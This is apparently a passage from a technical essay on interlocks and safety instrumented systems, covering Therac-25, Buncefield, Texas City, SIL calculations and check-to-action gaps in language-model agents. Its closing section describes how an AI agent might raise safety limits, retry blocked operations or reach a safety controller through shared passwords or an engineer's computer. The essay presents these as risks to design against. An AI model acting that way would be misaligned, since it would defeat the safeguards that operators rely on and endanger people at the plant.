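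Suppose the agent calls a tool named "close drain valve" and receives the word "success". Depending on how the tool was written, it may return "success" once the driver has accepted a correctly written command, once the controller has switched on the motor, or only after the switch on the valve's stem has registered "closed". The agent can't distinguish these cases from the word alone. Unless the tool's code or documentation shows otherwise, the agent should treat "success" as a command acknowledgement, the weakest of the four grades.

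The agent should therefore read the stem switch next, then confirm that the drain line carries no flow or that the level holds steady long enough to reveal a significant leak. If the switch reads "closed" but the level is falling, the agent should treat the drain as open and leave the feed valve shut. The lower grades still help locate the fault. An accepted command with no motor current suggests a problem in the wiring or the motor, while a "closed" reading with liquid still flowing suggests a worn seal or a bad switch.

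Tool authors can return separate fields instead of a single status word: the time the controller accepted the command, the position of the valve stem and when the switch last changed, and the flow in the drain line. If the plant has no sensor for one of these, the field should read "not measured". The model then has less reason to guess, and an engineer reading the log can tell what the agent knew.

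An agent can still dismiss better feedback. Zewe had a temperature reading that contradicted the light, but he found a plausible reason to set it aside. A language model can do the same, particularly when its context already records that the drain closed successfully. The stem switch and flow sensor should therefore also connect directly to the feed valve's interlock, so that the valve stays shut when they detect an open drain, even if the agent dismisses their readings.

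## Therac-25: the same software fault with and without a hardware interlock

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the US and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from the effects. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults but injured nobody, because separate circuits kept its beam off when the fault occurred. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

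### Why the turntable mattered

The machine used a beam of accelerated electrons in two ways. To treat shallow tissue, it sent the electrons directly into the patient, with magnets spreading the beam to a safe concentration. To reach deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped flattener that made the dose even. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron mode did, according to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the article.

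A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position had a mirror and an ordinary light, which let the operator see where the beam would strike. If the X-ray current came on while the target and flattener were out of the way, the patient received an intense electron beam. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, although a small area can tolerate more.

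Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks that confirmed the turntable's position before treatment. AECL replaced many of them with software checks. Three small switches signaled the position to the computer, which both determined whether treatment could start and turned on the beam. One programming error could therefore produce a dangerous command and also keep the software check from blocking it.

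### The eight-second fault at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a man 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. She pressed return through the remaining fields, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

The program ran several tasks at once, and they communicated through shared memory. The fault developed in five steps:

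1. The keyboard task stored "X-ray" and, when the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, marked data entry as complete.
2. A set-up task read the entry, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator corrected the mode within those eight seconds, and the keyboard task stored "electron".
4. Another task read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
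5. The set-up task finished with the magnets, found data entry marked as complete, and moved on with the X-ray settings still loaded.

The set-up task checked for edits while it waited, but a coding error disabled that check after the first of several delays. The "complete" mark meant only that the cursor had once reached the bottom of the screen, and the operator might have moved it back up since. Nothing compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

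Later simulations put the man's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. He died five months after the accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died within a month.

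The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the error, and found that it depended on typing speed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to edit quickly. Ordinary testing can easily miss a fault like this, because a careful tester types more slowly than an experienced operator.

### The skipped check at Yakima

On 17 January 1987, a different fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington. The operator had used the mirror position to line up the beam and then gave the "set" command to return the turntable to its treatment position.

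While the machine got ready, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to a variable on each pass. Another task checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command when the variable was zero, so the program skipped the check and allowed the beam to start with the mirror still in its path.

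The patient should have received 86 rads in total. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested 4,000 to 5,000 rads per attempt, and the operator made two attempts. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose.

AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass. The original design failed in the unsafe direction, because the counter overflowed to the value that meant "safe to proceed". A safer permissive would require a particular value that the program could write only after confirming that the turntable was in position.

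### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Therac-20 shared software ancestry with the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented with the controls and found that the students had caused the failures by editing prescriptions in unusual ways that triggered the same bug.

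Leveson and Turner describe the software fault as "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, because independent circuits monitored the sweeping of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the fault occurred.

This is close to a natural experiment, though the two machines differed in other ways. The Therac-20 was an older design that could run without a computer, whereas AECL designed the Therac-25 around one. The comparison also covers only the editing fault, not the one at Yakima. Still, the outcomes differed because the Therac-20's circuits did not use the program's record of the prescription, so an error in that record could not affect them.

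The interlock also hid the bug. The fuses had been blowing ever since the Chicago centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced the cause until people had died elsewhere. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. When an interlock trips, the controller may have just issued a dangerous command, so engineers should investigate. They should also be wary of treating the software's good record as a reason to remove an interlock, since the interlock may be the reason for that record.

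Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Hardware also fails, but usually in fewer ways, so its failures are easier to protect against. Design errors in software are harder to find.

### Low readings and the "proceed" key

After the first overdose at Tyler, the console showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 requested. The beam was too intense for the ion chambers that measured the dose, so they saturated and gave a low reading. Hager had the same problem when he recreated the fault, measuring about 804 rads before he realized that his own chamber had saturated. At Yakima the console showed no dose, and the turntable's mirror position had no ion chamber. An instrument that measures an effect has to work during an accident as well as in normal use.

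The console also displayed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause". A sheet on the machine explained the code only as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times. The operator at Tyler pressed it while her patient was getting up to find help, and the beam struck him again. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

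Pressing "P" was normal practice. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator testified that her instructors had told her the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator restarted treatment four times because the display read "no dose". An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. People who see dozens of harmless stops learn to treat stops as an inconvenience, so false blocks can make a machine more dangerous as well as less productive.

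### A hundred-thousandfold improvement

AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty position switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed how the computer interpreted the switches and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

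Leveson and Turner consider the claim hard to justify and warn against relying on such figures. They suggest that AECL may have combined the switch's failure probability with those of other interlocks without including the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis also excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

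To see how much an omission like this matters, suppose that switch faults and software faults each cause one overdose per 1,000 machine-years. Making the switch 100,000 times more reliable would only about halve the total number of overdoses, because the software faults would remain.

The claim also delayed the discovery of another overdose. When a Yakima patient developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff did not suspect the machine, and the hospital's physicist later cited AECL's figure as the reason.

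In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended a better safeguard, a potentiometer to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. This sensor's electrical output varies with the turntable's angle. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent position interlock in November, but AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end treatment, but AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

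After the 1987 accident at Yakima, the FDA told AECL that its plan to correct the software was insufficient and that "hardware interlocking of the turntable" appeared necessary. The agency asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment in the meantime. FDA staff explained in an internal memorandum that the agency could not find every way the software might fail.

The final plan, in July 1987, included the potentiometer and a block on the beam whenever the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions. It also added a hardware trip circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the cause. The old system had needed three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. After any dose-related stop, the operator now had to re-enter the whole prescription instead of just pressing "P".

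### Closing the check-to-action gap

At Tyler, the program read a prescription and acted on that reading eight seconds later, after the operator had changed the prescription. Security researchers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". Designers can deal with it by keeping the state from changing between the check and the action, by reading the state again just before acting, or by making the check and the action a single operation.

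AECL could have kept the state from changing by locking the keyboard while the machine set its magnets. Lockout similarly keeps a machine's state from changing during repair. But a lock also keeps others from working, and an agent may hold it for minutes while reasoning or waiting for approval. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, argue that holding a database transaction open for that long is impractical. A software lock also can't prevent physical changes such as a valve leaking.

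Taking another reading just before acting shortens the delay between reading and action but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier vessel example, the second line added 120 litres while the agent reasoned and sent its command. If the software took a new reading 0.13 seconds before opening the valve, the line would add only 1.3 litres between that reading and the valve opening.

The agent can combine the check and the action in one conditional command, such as "open the feed valve only if the vessel holds less than 400 litres and the drain is shut." The valve's controller tests the condition and acts immediately, with no model reasoning in between. But adding 600 litres takes time, and the drain could open halfway through, so the equipment also needs an interlock or trip that keeps checking until the action ends.

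### The gap in language-model agents

Researchers have measured the gap between checking and acting mainly in office and web software. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks, such as banking and travel booking, and judged that 56 required an agent to act on something that could have changed since the agent checked it. Merging the check and the action into one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

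In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten web-browsing agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. The researchers then added separate software to one agent that cancelled an action if the page had changed. This cut its failures from 14 of 14 cases to none, and shortened the time between the last check of the page and the action from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Warning the agent in its prompt made no measurable difference.

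*EnvOS* (Kadu and Gopal, 2026) also found that reminders helped little when a value changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 clinic-booking tasks unaided, two when reminded to check the source again, and 15 when the system showed it the new value. This suggests that a tool should supply a fresh reading automatically instead of relying on the model to ask for one.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of checks. The researchers scripted 16 kinds of database operation, such as restarting a failed job, and forced changes in the gap before each one ran. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless.

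| Check before writing to the database | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Write only if this record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check because the researchers timed each change to fall just after it. When changes arrived at random, the check did much better, but it still let through unsafe writes on up to 0.2% of attempts.

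The last row's result depends on someone listing the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the check allowed all five. Likewise, a feed valve whose check covers only the level and the drain would open for the wrong chemical.

The evidence used in a check must also come from outside the model. Some checks compared a record's current version number with the one the agent had read. When the model supplied the earlier number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a different number that happened to match the changed record. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software stored the number instead.

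Robot arms have much less time. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated arms controlled by models that turn camera images into movements. When the target moved at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which it travelled only a centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Some of the loss came from the arm pausing while the model computed. *RAVEL* (2026) isolated the effect of old images by freezing the simulation during computation. Success fell from 46.89% with images two control steps old to 31.11% with images eight steps old.

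For slower tasks, *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) allows a robot agent only one action that changes its surroundings before it must take a new observation. If observations repeatedly fail, the robot stops. The rule prevents a long series of actions based on one old image, but it requires more model calls and causes longer delays.

Agents can also develop something like the "proceed" habit. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe operations and recorded how often four small open models tried again. The models retried after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the record had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of it, but after only 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. Larger models may behave differently.

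An unclear error can also follow an action that succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether an action has already taken effect before retrying it. For example, if a command to add 600 litres times out, the agent should read the level before resending the command, or it may add the 600 litres twice. If the feed valve's interlock blocks the command, the tool should return "blocked: drain valve open" rather than a code like "Malfunction 54".

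## Buncefield and the design of safety instrumented systems

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England had the kind of separate safeguard that the Therac-25 lacked. Staff in the control room could see the tank's petrol level on a gauge, and an independent switch near the top of the tank was meant to stop the filling if the gauge or the staff failed. On 11 December 2005 the gauge and the switch both failed, and the tank overflowed. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

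The accident led British regulators and fuel companies to adopt stricter rules for safety instrumented systems (SIS). An SIS uses sensors, logic and actuators, separate from normal control, to bring a process to a safe state. Engineers can calculate how often an SIS is likely to fail when needed, which helps them choose equipment and test intervals, but this calculation would not have predicted the failure at Buncefield.

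### The night of the overflow

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, by the two agencies that jointly regulate major industrial hazards in England, is the fullest account of the causes. At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the next morning, the level on the control room screen stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. Three alarms depended on the same gauge, and none sounded because the reading had stuck below all three alarm levels.

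By 05:37 petrol was spilling out of vents in the tank's roof, and the independent switch had not tripped. In the still air, a white vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firefighting water pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then, and the fire burned for five days.

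The supervisors had little chance of noticing the stuck reading. They normally relied on the alarms to know when to act. A single screen served all the tanks and could fully display only one at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. A different site controlled the pipeline filling the tank, and the supervisors could not see the flow rate, so they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The screen had a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that.

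*Buncefield* (Macleod, 2025) explains that some supervisors did not trust the level gauges, so they brought in an alarm clock and set it for the time when a tank should be nearly full, which they worked out from the filling rate. This was a crude independent check, and it needed a known, steady flow. If a tank had room for 1,375 cubic metres, they would set the clock for two and a half hours at the lower flow rate, but at the higher rate the tank would fill in about an hour and a half. Macleod notes that staff used the clock for the one pipeline they partly controlled, which was not the one filling Tank 912.

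### A switch that needed a padlock

Tank 912 had a deck that floated on the petrol. If the petrol rose too high, the deck would lift a weight that hung from the independent switch. This would raise a magnet and operate an electrical contact, which would sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

A lever on the switch let technicians test the contact without filling the tank. Its position determined whether the switch worked:

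| Lever position | Effect on Tank 912's switch |
|---|---|
| Raised | Sets off the alarm circuit, as if the deck had lifted the weight |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had included the lowered position because some customers used the same switch to detect a low level. Tank 912 had no use for that position. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests. The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch without a padlock in July 2004, apparently because its staff thought the padlock was only meant to deter tampering. TAV had not told them otherwise. After each test, technicians left the lever either in the lowered, disabled position or free to fall into it.

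The test could not reveal this fault because the alarm circuit responded when a technician raised the lever, whether the lever had started out horizontal or lowered. A successful test confirmed only that the contact and the wiring worked, not that the switch would respond to rising petrol once the technician had left.

After the accident, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below horizontal. The pin is a better safeguard than the padlock because it removes the dangerous position and nobody has to remember to refit it.

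### A gauge that had stuck fourteen times

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August 2005, or about once a week. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, whose engineers never established the cause. Nobody recorded the failures in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

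The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often disabled, and the Competent Authority points out that each problem left the site more dependent on the other safeguard. Managers did not consider the two problems together, although one supervisor did ask for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

Staff at the site had also used tanks without this protection before. By the first week of April 2004 they knew that Tank 912's previous switch was broken, but they kept using the tank, and Motherwell did not fit the new switch until 1 July. A neighbouring petrol tank had been in use without a working switch for at least nine months.

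### Checking that the level moves as expected

A stuck gauge can show a plausible level, so its failure becomes obvious only when someone compares the reading with what the level should be doing. An expected-movement check makes this comparison automatically. It calculates how much the tank's contents should have changed by multiplying the net flow (flow in minus flow out) by the elapsed time. If the measured change differs from this by more than a set tolerance, the check raises an alarm or stops the filling.

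If the tolerance for Tank 912 had been 50 cubic metres, the alarm would have sounded at about 03:10, almost two and a half hours before the overflow. With 550 cubic metres an hour flowing in and nothing flowing out, the stuck gauge's error would have exceeded the tolerance in about five and a half minutes. A smaller tolerance gives an earlier warning but also more false alarms, because gauges and flow meters are never exact.

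The supervisors did not have the flow measurement that this version requires. They could have estimated the flow from how fast the tank was filling, but that would have relied on the same gauge. A simpler version requires only a record that the tank is receiving fuel, and raises an alarm if the level reading does not change for, say, ten minutes. It can give false alarms when a tank is filling from a pipeline and supplying road tankers at the same time, because the outflow may match the inflow and hold the level steady.

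The gauging system at Buncefield let an operator enter the intended movement of a tank, and could raise an alarm if the level's actual direction disagreed. Staff did not normally use this function as intended, and it was not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night. Correct setup and use might still not have been enough, since the Competent Authority attributes the ability to raise an alarm on an unexpected static reading to later versions of the system.

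The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) encouraged companies to compare tank levels with pipeline flows, planned movements and other available data. This would let them find a faulty gauge before they had to rely on the tank's last safeguard.

Nine months before Buncefield, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 after workers overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower. Liquid had flowed in for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The level transmitter covered only the bottom nine feet and was miscalibrated. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), its reading fell from 97% to 78% as the tower filled that morning. The 78% reading corresponded to 7.9 feet, but the liquid was 158 feet deep. An alarm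 driven by the transmitter had been on since 3:09 a.m., but the separate high-level alarm never sounded. The day before the explosion, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time. The control panel could have calculated the total liquid in the tower, but nobody had configured it to do so, according to the board's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007). That calculation would have shown that the transmitter's reading was falling while the liquid level rose.

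The same check would help an agent that fills the 1,000-litre vessel from the earlier examples. If the feed runs at 5 litres a second, the vessel should gain 50 litres in ten seconds. A much smaller gain could mean that the feed valve is partly shut, the gauge has stuck or the drain is open. The controller can close the feed without identifying the cause. But the check works only while liquid is flowing, so it cannot show that a steady reading was right before filling began.

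### Separate sensor, logic and valve

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 2003, a year before Motherwell fitted the switch at Buncefield. IEC (2026) still lists the second edition, from 2016, with an amendment from 2017.

Each safety function has a sensor to detect the danger, logic to determine whether to act, and a final element, usually a valve, to carry out the action. These parts should be separate from the normal controls, as in the safety shutdown systems described earlier. After Buncefield, the investigation board recommended that large petrol tanks have an automatic overfill prevention system that is "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge.

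The vessel's float switch, described earlier, met only part of this requirement. It had its own sensor and circuit, but it stopped the flow by closing the ordinary feed valve. If that valve jammed open, the vessel would overfill and the switch could not stop it. A full safety instrumented system would have a second valve in the feed line, which the normal controls could not open or hold open.

The designer must also define the safe state. For the vessel, this is a closed feed line, so the second valve should also spring shut when it loses power. In other cases the choice is harder. Closing a valve too quickly on a long pipeline can cause a damaging pressure surge, and a tank fed by a refinery process may need its inflow diverted instead. At Three Mile Island, the safe state for the emergency cooling pumps was to keep running.

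The system must act early enough to reach that state. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which regulators, companies and trade unions wrote after Buncefield, works through an example. A tank 20 metres high holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If the trip takes two minutes to stop the flow, another 40 cubic metres will enter and raise the level by 8 centimetres. The trip must therefore act at least 8 centimetres below the overflow point. An alarm that gives people five minutes to respond is set another 20 centimetres lower.

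The guidance rules out automatic reset, so the valve must not reopen by itself when the level drops. If it did, the tank could fill to the trip point again and again without anyone looking into the cause.

IEC 61511 allows a safety instrumented function to include a person who responds to an alarm. But the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board recommended automatic protection, arguing that an emergency that distracts operators from the gauge may also keep them from responding to the final alarm. Two alarms that depend on the same busy person share a likely cause of failure, even if their sensors and wires are separate.

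### Safety integrity levels

A trip may sit idle for years, so its owner cannot judge it by whether the plant is running well. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function fails to act when it is needed. IEC 61511 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | PFD | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands |
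| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

To choose a level, engineers estimate how often the normal controls will fail and decide how often they can tolerate an accident. The investigation board cites data from a US operator that indicate one overfill in every 3,300 filling operations. At that rate, a tank filled 330 times a year would overfill once a decade. If the company can tolerate an overflow only once in 1,000 years, it needs a safety function that fails on no more than 1 demand in 100, a PFD of 0.01. This estimate is rough because the US figure counts overfills that happened despite the tanks' existing protection, so the normal controls probably failed more often.

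According to the board, most safety instrumented systems in British chemical and petrochemical plants are SIL 1 or SIL 2. The Process Safety Leadership Group set SIL 1 as the minimum for large petrol tanks. It also said that companies cannot claim a PFD below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm with a human response, and should not claim SIL 2 or higher for a safety function that includes an operator.

### From a failure rate to a probability

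A single channel is one sensor and the equipment that carries its signal. Some of its faults are noticed when they occur. In a fail-safe circuit, for example, a broken wire closes the valve, which prompts a repair. The calculation deals with dangerous undetected faults, such as a float stuck in its lower position. These remain hidden until someone does a proof test or the tank overflows.

Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, and let T be the time between proof tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the channel has failed is zero. After a time t, it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero after one test to λT just before the next. A demand can come at any point in between, so the average chance of failure is half the final value:

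PFD = λT/2

Suppose the channel has 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λT is 0.0175, and the PFD is about 0.0088, just inside the SIL 2 range. The channel would fail on about 1 demand in 114. Testing every month would reduce the PFD to about 0.0007.

This result assumes that each test finds every dangerous fault. If the test finds only 80% of them, the others stay hidden until the plant replaces the channel, which we assume happens after ten years. The 80% contribute 0.0070 to the PFD. The remaining 20% contribute 0.0175, because they have ten years to build up instead of one. The total is about 0.025, which is nearly three times the original figure and meets only SIL 1.

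Tank switches are particularly prone to this problem. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board noted that the only complete test of a switch inside a tank is to raise the liquid to the switch, which risks causing the overfill the switch is meant to prevent. It suggested placing the sensor in a small external tank connected to the main one at the critical height. Technicians could then test the sensor with real liquid by filling the small tank.

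The PFD of the whole function is roughly the sum of the PFDs of its sensor, logic and valve, since the function fails if any one of them fails. If the sensor and valve each have a PFD of 0.0088 and the logic has a PFD of 0.0001, the total is about 0.018. Even a perfect sensor would only reduce this to 0.0089. To get below that, the designer would also need to improve the valve or test it more often.

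### Two channels and their common causes

One way to improve the sensor is to add a second channel and let either one trip the valve. Protection then fails only if both channels have failed. If the channels are fully independent, the chance of this at time t is (λt)². Averaged over the interval between tests, it is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001 with the same numbers. This is slightly worse than the 0.00008 given by multiplying the two separate PFDs, because both channels are most likely to have failed late in the interval.

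Real channels are rarely fully independent. The same sticky residue can jam two floats, or a technician can set both switches at the wrong height. When one cause disables two or more supposedly separate safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose 10% of dangerous failures have a shared cause that disables both channels. These failures behave like those of a single channel, so they contribute 0.1 × λT/2, or 0.00088. The other 90% are independent and contribute (0.9 × λT)²/3, or 0.00008. The total is about 0.00096, more than nine times the figure for full independence.

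The second channel is still worthwhile because it reduces the PFD to about a ninth of the single-channel figure, but shared causes account for more than 90% of what remains. A third identical channel would reduce the total only from 0.00096 to 0.00088. The designer would gain more by making the two channels different, for instance by using a float and a radar sensor that different people calibrate. The 10% in this example is an assumption, and halving it to 5% would almost halve the PFD.

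### Two out of three

When either of two channels can trip the valve, either can also trip it by mistake. A false trip is a type of false block because it stops an action that would have been safe. If each channel causes one false trip every ten years, two channels cause about one every five years. False trips cost money and can be dangerous, since restarting a plant is riskier than running it steadily. They also lead people to distrust the system, as the frequent pauses of the Therac-25 did.

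A 2-out-of-3 system has three channels and trips when any two signal a trip. One faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. Technicians can also test one channel at a time while the other two protect the plant.

The system fails if any two of its three channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so if the channels fail independently, its PFD is three times that of the two-channel system. The table compares the arrangements on the assumption that 10% of dangerous failures and 10% of false trips have a shared cause, and that technicians repair a channel within a day of a false signal.

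| Arrangement | PFD if fully independent | PFD with 10% shared causes | False trips with 10% shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.0001 | 0.00096 | About one in 5 years |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | About one in 100 years |

When failures with a shared cause are included, 2-out-of-3 voting is only slightly less likely to trip when needed than the two-channel system, and it has about one-twentieth as many false trips. However, the third channel must be bought and maintained. Two channels may be better for a small vessel where a false trip wastes a few minutes, but voting is more attractive for a large refinery unit that takes days to restart.

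Voting does not help if all three channels depend on one reading, because three programs that read the same stuck gauge will agree.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

With the failure rate used above and a monthly test, the Buncefield switch would have a PFD of about 0.0007, which is in the range for SIL 3. But the calculation assumes that the switch works after each test, and at Buncefield the test left it disabled.

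The formula can include this error. Let p be the chance that a technician leaves the switch disabled after a test, and suppose that it stays disabled until the next test. The PFD is then roughly λT/2 + p. If technicians make the mistake once in 100 tests, monthly testing gives a PFD of about 0.011, almost all of it from the mistake. More frequent testing reduces the first term but not the second. At Buncefield nothing held the lever up after a test, so p was probably close to 1. A second switch of the same type would not have helped, because the same technicians would have left its padlock off for the same reason.

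Time out of service has a similar effect. Tank 912's previous switch was broken for nearly three months in 2004 while the tank remained in use. That alone put the switch's average PFD for the year above 0.2, too high even for SIL 1.

An analyst could have added p to the calculation only after realizing that the lever could disable the switch, which nobody at the depot or at Motherwell knew. AECL's claim of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in the Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because an estimate doesn't cover causes of failure that the analyst left out.

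Defenders of IEC 61511 can reply that the PFD is only one of its requirements, and that the standard also covers how a company manages its safety systems from design to dismantling. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a guide to the second edition, lists changes to the rules on bypasses, the measures that compensate for them, and proof testing after repairs. The Process Safety Leadership Group summarizes the management duties for fuel depots. Companies should review every modification before making it, give test work to competent people with written procedures, and record each demand, false trip and fault that a test reveals. They should then use these records to adjust the test interval. At least one competent person from outside the design team should help assess the system before it enters service.

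These duties address what went wrong at Buncefield. In 2004 the depot replaced one type of switch with another without formally reviewing the change. A reviewer who compared the two designs would have had good reason to ask what the new padlock was for, and a written test procedure could have ended with an instruction to refit the padlock.

The reply defends the standard convincingly, but it also means that a PFD is less informative on its own. The number holds only if people carry out the management duties, and a company can easily appear to carry them out when it does not. The depot's safety report called for a formal review whenever staff replaced critical equipment. The depot's auditors checked that management systems existed, but not whether anyone used them. A buyer or regulator should therefore treat a SIL rating as a claim about equipment in good order, and ask for recent test records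 and a list of current bypasses to find out whether the equipment is still in that condition.

### When an AI agent runs the normal controls

Suppose an AI agent runs a vessel's normal controls, and a safety instrumented system with its own level sensor, logic and valve protects the vessel from overfilling. The agent should be confined to the normal controls, because any part of the safety system that it can change is no longer independent of its mistakes.

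The agent should have no write access to the safety logic or its limits. If it wrongly believes that the vessel holds 1,500 litres instead of 1,000, it may treat a trip at 950 litres as an error and raise the limit. The false belief would then cause the overfill and remove the protection against it. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the gauge's alarm settings. The Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but considered it a security weakness.

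Bypasses need the same protection. A plant cannot always ban bypasses, because technicians sometimes have to disable a sensor briefly to test or repair it. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows overrides on a system's inputs only where a company can justify them, and advises against any on its outputs. An agent could request a bypass and give a reason, but a person should have to grant it with a physical key or a separate login that the agent cannot use. The bypass should expire automatically. The agent's reason is not independent evidence, because a false reading may have led to the request, so the person should first check the equipment or an instrument that does not report through the agent.

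An agent that can write and run code might reach the safety controller even after the obvious commands are removed from its list of tools. It might use an engineer's computer, a shared password or a database from which the controller loads its limits. The plant can close these routes with a separate network and a key switch that blocks changes to the controller while the controller is running. Engineers should then test the separation by attempting a change with the agent's permissions, as a technician tries to start a machine after locking it out.

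The same model should also not write both the control programs and the safety programs without independent review. Claude wrote the laser controller at QuEra, and an engineer could also ask a model to write a vessel's filling program and its trip logic. If the model misunderstands the vessel's capacity, it may make the same error in both programs, and both could then fail together even if they run on separate hardware.

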